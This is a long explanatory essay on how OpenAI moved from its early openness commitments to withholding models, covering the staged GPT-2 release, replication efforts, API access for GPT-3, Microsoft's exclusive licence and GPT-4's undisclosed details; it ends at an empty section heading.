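# How OpenAI moved away from open releases, from GPT-2 to 2024

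## What OpenAI first promised to share

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several colleagues launched it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that would share its work with the public. Much of its reputation rests on its GPT language models, which learn to predict the next word from large quantities of text and can then write prose, answer questions or produce computer code. OpenAI grew less open with these models over time. It released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, sold access to GPT-3 and GPT-4 without giving customers the models themselves, and by GPT-4 had stopped explaining how it built them. Musk and other critics accused the company of breaking a founding promise, which OpenAI denied. The disagreement is partly about what OpenAI committed to in its first years and partly about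 which parts of a model those commitments covered.

### The parts of a model

To make a language model, a developer chooses an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. It then collects a dataset and runs training code, which passes the text through the architecture many times and adjusts internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. According to OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020, the annual return that American nonprofits file with the tax authorities, the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 has 175 billion. After training, the developer can publish or withhold the architecture, dataset, training code and weights separately. It can also write a research paper or let people use the model on its own servers.

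| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on their own machines, alter it by further training, examine its inner workings | An account of how the developer made it |
| Training code | Train a new model by the same procedure, look for mistakes in the procedure | The data, the computing power and the finished model |
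| Dataset | Check what the model learned from, including private text or the answers to tests; train other models on it | The finished model and the method |
| Architecture and training details | Build something similar, judge where an improvement came from and what it cost | An exact copy |
| Research paper | Study and criticise the method; repeat the work if the paper gives enough detail | Whatever the authors left out |
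| Use through a server (API access) | Send text and receive text, test the model's behaviour, build products on it | Any copy of the model, and any say over changes to it |

Running a model requires its weights and enough of its architecture to load them, so developers normally publish the two together in what is called an open-weight release. This does not let an outsider reproduce the model from scratch, which takes the code, the data, the training details and, for a large model, a lot of money for computing. An open-weight release is also very hard to reverse, because people who have downloaded the model can keep running it and can remove its safeguards with further training.

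An application programming interface (API) lets other people's software use a model while the company that built it stays in control. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3 through an API in 2020, it admitted only "select, approved developers". OpenAI told the tax authorities that it reviewed every app before launch.

The term "open source" comes from software, where it means publishing code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The strict equivalent for a language model would be to publish everything others need to do the same with the model, which is much more than the weights. The parties to the dispute over OpenAI have used the term more loosely, and it matters each time whether they mean releasing code, releasing weights or just regularly publishing research.

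### The commitments of 2015 and 2016

OpenAI introduced itself in a blog post on 11 December 2015. It said its goal was to advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quotes this statement at length. In the same post, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world.

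OpenAI's launch post stated only a mild intention. It encouraged researchers to publish, which left the decision to them and to management. Its list of things to publish left out weights and datasets, probably because laboratories in 2015 mostly thought of sharing research as sharing papers and code. The post did not pledge to give away finished models, though its general spirit made it easy to read that way.

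Three days earlier OpenAI had filed a document with more legal force, the certificate of incorporation that created the nonprofit under Delaware law. The certificate is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a packet it sent to California's charity regulator. It gives the corporation the specific purpose of funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and adds that OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

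The directors of a charity have to pursue the purposes in its certificate, and *Not for Private Gain* points out that the attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce that duty. So the clause did bind OpenAI, though it is harder to say how much. "Will seek to" requires an effort but doesn't guarantee a result. "Technology" could mean code, weights, data or all of them, and the certificate has no definition of "open source" to narrow it down. Nor does it specify when open-sourcing is "applicable" or who decides, which in practice left the matter to the board. The first half of the same sentence is much firmer, because its promise that the resulting technology "will benefit the public" has no qualifier.

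OpenAI could argue from this that public benefit was the duty and open-sourcing only one means to it, so the board could withhold a model whenever release would do harm. That is a natural reading, but a corporation that had stopped trying to open-source anything, or that withheld models mainly to protect its sales, could hardly claim to be "seeking" to do so. The reason for withholding a model therefore also matters under the clause. According to Not for Private Gain, Delaware courts read a certificate much as they read a contract, applying the plain meaning where there is one and looking at outside evidence where the terms are ambiguous. "When applicable" is very ambiguous, which is one reason the founders' private emails later attracted so much attention.

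The directors could also change the clause. Under the bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016, the directors were also the corporation's members, who could vote on any amendment to the certificate. The bylaws gave donors no such vote. Musk and Altman were both directors when OpenAI sent these papers to California in August 2017. However, one article "irrevocably dedicated" the corporation's property to the purposes in the certificate. This allows the argument that money given under the original wording stays tied to it, and a version of this argument reached court in Musk's lawsuit.

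OpenAI made its most specific promises to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) when it applied for tax-exempt status on 1 September 2016. The Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes several passages from the application. OpenAI said it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis". It would regularly post its findings online and share its own software "under open source software licenses". It planned no "role in developing commercial products or equipment" and no joint ventures with for-profit organisations. The IRS granted the exemption two months later.

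Here, unlike in the certificate, OpenAI specified what it would share (software), under what terms (open-source licences) and roughly how often. It still did not mention weights, and few people in 2016 were asking whether a file of learned numbers counts as "software". The research that OpenAI described to the IRS consisted of an agent that could play many different games, a robot for housework and a system that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language, which is the only one of the three that resembles what OpenAI later sold.

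In the same application OpenAI wrote that it "intends to retain the ownership of any intellectual property it develops". This is compatible with the promise of open-source licences, because only an owner can grant a licence. But it meant that OpenAI would decide what to share one release at a time. If it had promised to put its work in the public domain, it would have given up that choice in advance.

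Such an application describes plans, and the law allows plans to change. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the Associated Press that an organisation in OpenAI's position must report these changes on its annual returns, and that OpenAI had done so. That seems right as a matter of tax law, but the application still matters as evidence because in it OpenAI explained to a government agency why it deserved to pay no tax.

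### How the commitments changed

For its first two years, OpenAI also included a sentence about openness in the mission statement on its tax returns: "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the returns year by year and found that the sentence was gone from the 2018 return. Someone may well have deleted it after OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it was holding back GPT-2, because nonprofits file after the year has ended, sometimes long after (OpenAI signed its 2020 return in November 2021). The deletion therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had given up on openness before the GPT-2 decision.

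The Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018, is better evidence of the earlier change. OpenAI presented it as "the strategy we've refined over the past two years". Its stated mission is to ensure that all of humanity benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI said that it was releasing most of its research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in the future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The policy database AGORA summarises this passage as a commitment to publish, subject to safety and security limits. OpenAI did not say how serious those concerns had to be to limit publishing, or how it would weigh them. Ten months later, it quoted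 the passage to justify its handling of GPT-2.

That forecast gives only safety and security as reasons to publish less. Money became another possible reason in March 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, that could accept investment. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers attributed the decision to the rising cost of computing power. They wrote that GPT-3 needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, the first model in the series, had needed two years earlier. Donations could not keep up, since the nonprofit raised $130.5 million from donors in total, according to Not for Private Gain, and OpenAI expected in 2019 that it would have to invest billions.

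The new company adopted the nonprofit's mission and answered to the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also transferred some assets to the company in exchange for a stake. OpenAI says an independent appraisal found that the stake matched the assets' value.

These arrangements concerned control and profit. They did not directly affect what OpenAI would publish, but they changed its incentives. In 2016 it had told the IRS that it planned neither commercial products nor joint ventures with for-profit organisations. From 2019 it had investors who could be paid only if OpenAI earned money, and it is difficult to charge for a model that anyone can download for free.

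OpenAI then amended its certificate to remove the open-source clause. Not for Private Gain quotes the new version, which states the corporation's purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". This gave legal force to the mission from the Charter. The certificate still barred OpenAI from operating for anyone's private gain. When OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the attorneys general required the new company to put the mission in its own certificate, according to Not for Private Gain's *November Update*.

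Accounts of the amendment's date differ. *Not for Private Gain* cites amended articles filed on 23 April 2020. The year 2022 comes from *Live updates*, the television station KTVU's running notes on the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In an entry on OpenAI's closing argument of 14 May 2026, the reporter wrote that "Altman said in 2022 OpenAI publicly amended its certification", removing the open-source mission so as not to speed up competitors. This can mean that the amendment happened in 2022, or that Altman was speaking in 2022 about an earlier amendment.

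The April 2020 date is much better supported. Lawyers cited a specific filing for it in a letter to the officials who regulate OpenAI, whereas the other date comes from one hurried and ambiguous sentence. OpenAI's 2020 tax return does not show which date is right. In it, OpenAI reported no significant changes to its governing documents, but the question covers only the period since OpenAI filed its previous return, and that period probably began after April 2020.

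Some doubt remains about the 2020 date, because the letter quotes the new purpose without mentioning the open-source clause, and the courtroom notes mention the clause without quoting the new text. A second amendment in 2022 is possible but unlikely, and the complete Delaware filings would settle the question. If the 2020 date is right, the clause was still in force throughout the staged release of GPT-2, and OpenAI had removed it by the time it began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

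## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

The Charter had forecast that safety concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing, and OpenAI first acted on this on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but said it would not release the full version. That version had 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights), more than ten times as many as GPT-1. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages of reasonable quality, OpenAI followed links that users of the discussion site Reddit had voted up.

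GPT-2 could continue almost any opening in a matching style, often for a page or more. OpenAI admitted in its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit. The model did poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

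OpenAI published a research paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to:

- write misleading news articles
- impersonate others online
- automate abusive or fake posts on social media
- automate spam and phishing, which is the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money

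People were already doing all of these things by hand. OpenAI's concern was that a language model would make them much cheaper.

OpenAI did not expect to keep the model to itself for long, since it knew that some other researchers could reproduce it and publish the result. It argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the AI community more time to discuss the consequences. This would work only if people used the extra time well and the first organisations to copy the model were less likely to misuse it than the general public. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months.

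### How the staged release worked

In February OpenAI did not promise to publish the full model and gave no timetable for doing so. In May it published the second of the model's four sizes and adopted what it called "staged release".

| Date (2019) | Size as first reported | Corrected size | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | Research paper, code for generating text |
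| May | 345 million | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, part of the training data, a basic detection method; larger models for partners only |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | Technical report, model legal agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.558 billion | Code, a trained detector |

Documents give different sizes for the same GPT-2 models because OpenAI's original parameter counts "were wrong due to an error", as OpenAI explained in a note with the published code. "117M" and "124M" refer to the same model, as do "345M" and "355M".

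At each stage OpenAI watched what people did with the published models while selected partners studied larger ones in private. OpenAI named four partners in August. Cornell University was studying whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was testing it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was working on detecting its output. OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the 774M model or a partner's findings could change this.

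The May release best shows how OpenAI made these decisions, because OpenAI listed some of the factors it considered. One was how easily users could get coherent text from each size of model. This was easier with the 345M model than with the 117M model, but harder than with the full model. A related factor was the role of humans in generating the text. A model saves a spammer less work if they have to generate many drafts and throw most of them away.

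OpenAI also considered whether others would soon build and publish something similar. It believed that training a model as capable as the 345M version was already "well within the reach of many actors", so withholding it would prevent little. Demand for beneficial uses also favoured release, and OpenAI said it had seen many such uses of the smallest model. Its own proof of concept counted against release. After further training on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write reviews for a given star rating and product category, which would be useful to someone faking them.

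The remaining factors were evidence of actual use, experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe, and advice from outsiders. OpenAI reported no specific findings on these and said it was still uncertain about some of the factors. It concluded that the 345M model carried more risk than the 117M model but substantially less than the full model.

The ease of replication probably mattered most, because publishing a model does little extra harm if someone else is about to publish an equally capable one. But OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each factor or what finding would have made it hold the model back, so outsiders could follow its reasoning but not predict its next decision.

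### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI published its findings in a technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, in August 2019 and revised the report in November. It also summarised the main results in its release announcements.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the model's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate a disinformation campaign whose staff use a model as a tool. The 72% therefore reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing, and unselected output would probably have scored lower. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, though it published the 774M model in the same announcement.

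For the November decision, the Cornell team had people rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small gain from 774M to the full model made it more inclined to publish. That was partly reasonable, since the 774M model was already public, but credibility ratings of finished text do not measure how easily a user can produce it, which OpenAI had also counted as a factor in May. Comparing each model only to the one before can also hide a large total gain. The full model scored 0.84 points above the 355M model, which OpenAI had published in May.

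OpenAI's researchers trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. Its detection rate was about 95%, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

A calculation shows why 95% accuracy is too low. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a model, and a detector judges 95% of both human and machine posts correctly. It will catch 9,500 machine posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six accusations will be false. With 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine posts and wrongly flag only 990 human ones.

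OpenAI's researchers also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, which is a reason for caution about releasing them. However, detectors trained on text from larger models were more accurate and robust. Access to the full GPT-2 could therefore help people build better detectors, and OpenAI gave this as a reason for publishing it.

The Middlebury researchers tested one kind of misuse by training GPT-2 further on material from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The altered models could generate propaganda for each. Automated detectors had low accuracy on this text, though they could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that an extremist group with GPT-2's weights could make such a model, but not that any group had done so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

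OpenAI also looked for actual misuse of GPT-2. By November, it had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or instances. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

### Attempts to copy the model

OpenAI's case for delay depended on how soon others could build their own GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, but none had published a full-size version. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The company Hugging Face chose not to release a large model, and so did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had jointly built a similar system called Grover.

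Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close to bypassing OpenAI's staged release. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a post from June 2019, Leahy described training a model the same size as the largest GPT-2 in about a week on computers Google lent for free. The project took around 200 hours of work and €600 to €800 of Leahy's own money. Because OpenAI had withheld its training code, Leahy had to guess several settings, including how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) changed during training. Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

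The copy was much weaker than the original. In *Addendum*, a follow-up post, Leahy compared the two on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47. Leahy thought the copy was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, but believed its faults were easy to fix and that others could use it to build a stronger model more quickly. Leahy decided not to release it.

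Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in late August. They had no previous experience with language models. Google donated the computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* to cost about $50,000. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets.

The Brown students adapted much of their code from Grover. Like OpenAI, Grover's developers had held back their largest models, but their published code made it easier to build a copy of GPT-2. The students also had to recreate OpenAI's dataset, and they published their version as OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month four years later.

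OpenAI's decision delayed the public release of a full-size model by about six months, in good part because other developers held back. OpenAI published its own full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). By then others had also released larger language models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule mainly to provide a complete test case of a staged release.

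### The criticisms and the replies

Some researchers thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to get attention, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The article also reports a milder criticism from Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

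The decision brought OpenAI publicity, and outsiders cannot know how much that motivated it. But OpenAI's later conduct suggests that the concern was real. It found partners, published results that included unflattering ones about its own detector, and then released the full model for free. The free release also makes it hard to argue that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in order to sell it.

Another complaint was that secrecy is bad for science. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made this case in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient. Zhang argued that researchers make faster progress when they can build on each other's code, and that they need the code to check surprising claims. Zhang also warned that other laboratories might imitate OpenAI and end the field's culture of sharing, and suggested that if OpenAI wanted a delay,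 it should commit to a release date.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He proposed giving the model to nonprofit institutions under contract for specific research, which is close to what OpenAI did with its partners. This arrangement helped only the researchers OpenAI chose. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they had tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers about details of the model and its evaluation, without success. OpenAI did not fully answer Zhang with the final release either, because it published the weights and code in November but not the whole dataset. GPT-2 ended up as an open-weight model but was never open source in the strict sense.

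Critics also disagreed with OpenAI about how dangerous the model was. Zhang pointed out contradictions in OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story in which unicorns have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and argued that nobody could directly misuse text of this quality. Even if the model improved, Zhang expected people to learn to distrust such text, as they had learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop. But Zhang had looked at the wrong set of unselected samples. After one of GPT-2's developers pointed this out, Zhang added a correction, writing that the right samples were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories".

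Zelikman replied that many forms of manipulation do not need long, consistent text. Someone who wants to make an opinion look popular can post thousands of short, varied comments, which end before the kind of contradiction that appears in the fourth paragraph of a story. The Photoshop comparison was also weaker than it looked, because people use written language for nearly everything they tell each other, and distrusting it would do them serious harm. I find the point about short comments persuasive about what GPT-2 could do, but it does not show that anyone would find the model cheaper or easier to use than their existing methods.

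The most accurate objection proved to be that others could easily copy the model. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for this reason, though it might set a precedent for later projects. Cohen went further, arguing that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, since large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI had expected the copying and said only that it was trying to gain time. In May it had also published samples for detection research, about 250,000 for each model and setting. But its own finding that detectors improve with text from larger models supports part of Cohen's argument.

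Huyen was right about the precedent. OpenAI joined a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups. Peter Eckersley, the association's research director, called the staged release "a useful experiment". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, notes that some researchers still recommended the approach. It also describes how staged release can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later.

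### What the lack of observed misuse shows

In November 2019, OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. By then, the smallest model had been public for almost nine months, the 355M model for six and the 774M model for less than three, but OpenAI had not yet published the full model. Its monitoring therefore mostly covered weaker models over short periods and could not establish that the full model was safe to release.

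Monitoring could also miss a lot of misuse. OpenAI could find people discussing misuse or sharing tools in places it could watch, but competent spammers had no reason to publicise what they were doing. Generated text was also difficult to recognise, as the work on detectors had shown. The lack of evidence makes large and careless misuse unlikely, but small or careful operations could more easily have gone unnoticed.

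The Cornell ratings are evidence against the delay being the reason for the apparent lack of misuse. Readers found the 774M model's text almost as credible as the full model's, and anyone could download the 774M model from August. The Brown students' full-size copy was also available from late August. If people had been held back mainly by not having the full model, some would probably have used these substitutes, although two or three months is not long to develop a new kind of fraud. More likely, GPT-2's text was still too unreliable to be worth the trouble. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as such text became more reliable and coherent.

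Clark, who had helped write the original announcement and later moved to the AI company Anthropic, recalled in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that OpenAI had used the model to make "some very confident claims about AI safety, policy, and the future". Willison (2024), in a post with the same title, quotes Clark's main lesson. Clark still thought that well-founded forecasts of harm would come true at some point, but that forecasters had a poor record of predicting its timing, extent and severity. This made it risky to justify present policies with imagined future dangers. Clark stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor the capabilities and social effects of AI systems more systematically. According to Willison, by the time of Clark's essay anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20.

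## GPT-3, GPT-4 and access without the weights

People ran GPT-2 on their own machines, so OpenAI could look for misuse only in places it had access to. It kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers, where it could monitor what customers did. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. The model was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and readers had difficulty telling its news articles from those written by people.

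GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Adapting GPT-2 to a task had usually meant training it further, which requires the weights. GPT-3's users could often get what they wanted by writing a good prompt, so OpenAI could sell access to the model without releasing the weights.

### How API access works

On 11 June OpenAI (2020) announced its API as a "text in, text out" service. The customer's software sent a piece of text, called a prompt, to OpenAI's servers, which ran the model on it and sent back a continuation. Customers could also supply data to train a model further, but OpenAI kept the altered weights.

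Before a customer could launch an application built on the API, OpenAI asked whether the use was supported, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. After launch, OpenAI could monitor the application, limit how much text it generated and cut it off for spam, harassment or other harmful uses.

Shevlane (2022) calls this kind of arrangement "structured access" and explains why it needs a server. To keep a model's safeguards in place, the developer must stop users from altering or copying the model. Running it on a server makes that much easier and lets the developer change the rules later.

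Shevlane gives examples of OpenAI's rules for GPT-3. Customers could use it to extract keywords from a passage but not to write spam, and OpenAI decided case by case whether they could use it for writing social media posts. OpenAI did not want customers to build open-ended chatbots, though it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. The developer of such a chatbot could place a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss politics. OpenAI could then check the prompts to see whether the developer had kept to this plan. OpenAI later dropped its objection to open-ended chatbots and released its own, ChatGPT, in November 2022.

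OpenAI loosened these controls over time. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list but continued to review applications and monitor use (OpenAI, 2021). It also listed nine kinds of banned content, including malware, political campaigning and adult material. OpenAI's current guidance, *Safety best practices*, recommends that customers attach a coded identifier to each user. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one person without blocking the customer's whole business.

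Under this system, outside researchers could no longer look inside the model, alter it freely or repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had retrained GPT-2 on extremist material in 2019. When two of them, McGuffie and Newhouse, assessed GPT-3 in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), OpenAI had released neither the model's code nor its weights, and they worked through the API.

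Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, met further problems when they compared GPT-3 with OPT-175B, an imitation they had built at Meta. They could not reproduce OpenAI's published results on one reading test through the API. Their own model did much better on a hate speech detection test, but they suspected that OpenAI had added safety controls to the API version of GPT-3. If so, they were not testing the model described in OpenAI's paper. OpenAI also said it was "constantly upgrading" its technology, so someone repeating a study later might get different answers from the same prompts.

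OpenAI set up an access programme for academics. By September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants and had admitted "a very limited number of researchers", with priority for work on fairness and representation. OpenAI therefore influenced who studied its model and what they studied. Shevlane suggests that developers could run outsiders' analysis tools on a private model and send back the results, which would restore some of what researchers lose without the weights.

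### OpenAI's reasons for choosing an API

In its announcement OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of open-sourcing the models. One was revenue, which would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. OpenAI had given only safety reasons for withholding anything with GPT-2, so openly citing revenue was a significant change. By March 2021, developers were using GPT-3 in more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. Revenue also explains why OpenAI kept the weights, since any cloud company that had them could have sold the same service without paying to train the model.

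OpenAI also argued that its models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could benefit from the weights. The size was a real obstacle, since GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and needs at least five of the 80-gigabyte chips that Meta used for OPT-175B. An API spared small businesses that expense, but OpenAI could have offered one and published the weights as well.

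The argument also fails for GPT-3's smaller versions. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes, starting at 125 million weights. Four of them were smaller than the full GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published, but OpenAI withheld those too. Cost cannot explain this, and danger is not a very convincing explanation. OpenAI may have wanted to protect its product or seen little reason to publish small models.

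The remaining reason was misuse, which OpenAI said it could respond to more easily through an API. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives some evidence for this, reporting that OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but people also used the model to promote dubious medical products and to role-play racist fantasies.

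OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because it feared long misleading articles. A trial then showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, as Zelikman had argued about GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had predicted the misuse badly, so it benefited from being able to change the rules, which it could not have done after publishing the weights.

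However, OpenAI did not publish statistics showing what share of misuse it caught. The control also works only while people cannot get a similar model elsewhere. I therefore think preventing misuse was a good reason for an API in 2020, but one that weakens as other developers catch up.

### Microsoft's exclusive licence

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI the year before and had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI (2020) announced the deal without using the word "exclusive", saying that Microsoft would use GPT-3 in its own products and services and that nothing would change for API customers.

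Neither company explained precisely what the licence covered. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that it gave Microsoft "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model* also reports that the price was undisclosed. In practice, Microsoft could build the technology into its software, while everyone else had to send text to a server. Microsoft later began selling access too, at first by invitation, through its Azure OpenAI Service (*New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*).

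OpenAI's argument about misuse is compatible with licensing the model to one large company under contract, but it does not explain why the licence had to be exclusive, since other large companies could have accepted the same conditions. The cost of running the model does not explain it either, because those companies could have afforded it. The simplest explanation is that exclusivity was something valuable OpenAI could give its main investor. Musk criticised the licence publicly at the time.

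### What OpenAI published about each model

Although OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, it described in detail how it had made the model. Brown and colleagues listed the number of layers, the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments to its weights) and the learning rate for all eight versions. They also gave the share of training data from each of five sources: about 60% from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages found through links, 8% from each of two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. They reported that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, and said that retraining the model to fix it would cost too much.

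OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's training dataset and identified the book collections in it only as "Books1" and "Books2". But the GPT-3 paper contained enough detail for Zhang and colleagues to write that their models and training settings "largely follow" it. Their OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks when given no examples. By comparison, Leahy had to guess how GPT-2's learning rate changed during training.

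Training a similar model was hard even with the GPT-3 paper's good description. Meta's researchers used 992 Nvidia A100 chips to train OPT-175B, and hardware failures forced them to restart the training by hand at least 35 times over two months. They published the model two years after the GPT-3 paper, along with a logbook of these problems. They let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion weights and gave researchers the largest on request. OpenAI's paper therefore helped rich competitors more than ordinary researchers, at least until those competitors shared their results.

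OpenAI stopped providing such details with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that the model was a Transformer, the standard type of language model, and that OpenAI had trained it on public and licensed data, then trained it further using people's judgements of its answers. The report gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

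| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published in stages | Withheld | Withheld |
| Code for running the model | Published | Withheld | Withheld |
| Number of weights | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | Described | Described in detail for eight sizes | Named only as a Transformer |
| Training data | Described, with part of it published | Five sources, with sizes and shares | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
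| Training settings and computing power | Incomplete | Described in detail | Withheld |
| Test results | Published | Published | Published, with software for running tests |
| Account of risks | Two versions of a report | Part of the paper | Long separate section |

OpenAI still reported GPT-4's results on many exams and wrote at length about the model's risks. This partly fits the forecast in the Charter, though OpenAI did not cite competition in the Charter as a reason for publishing less.

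Outsiders had to guess at the rest. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the report's few technical clues to estimate GPT-4's size. It estimated about 17 trillion weights for a conventional design and about 1.1 trillion for a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The estimates differ by a factor of 15, so they are of little use for judging what the model cost or how it compares with others.

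OpenAI did not specify which details it withheld for which reason. Knowing the number of weights would help a rival company plan its next model but would hardly help a scammer, who could not build GPT-4 anyway. That suggests competition was the main reason for many of the omissions. Competition and safety can overlap as reasons, since helping rivals could speed up a race in which developers neglect safety, and OpenAI's Charter had warned of such a race. But a company can use this argument to justify almost any trade secret.

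OpenAI continued to release the weights of some other models. According to the timeline in its post *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI open-sourced CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, in December 2020, but only announced DALL·E, which generates images. It also released Whisper, which transcribes speech. CLIP and Whisper can't write propaganda, and neither was OpenAI's main product, so releasing them was consistent with both the safety reason and the commercial one.

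### Sutskever's explanation and the replies

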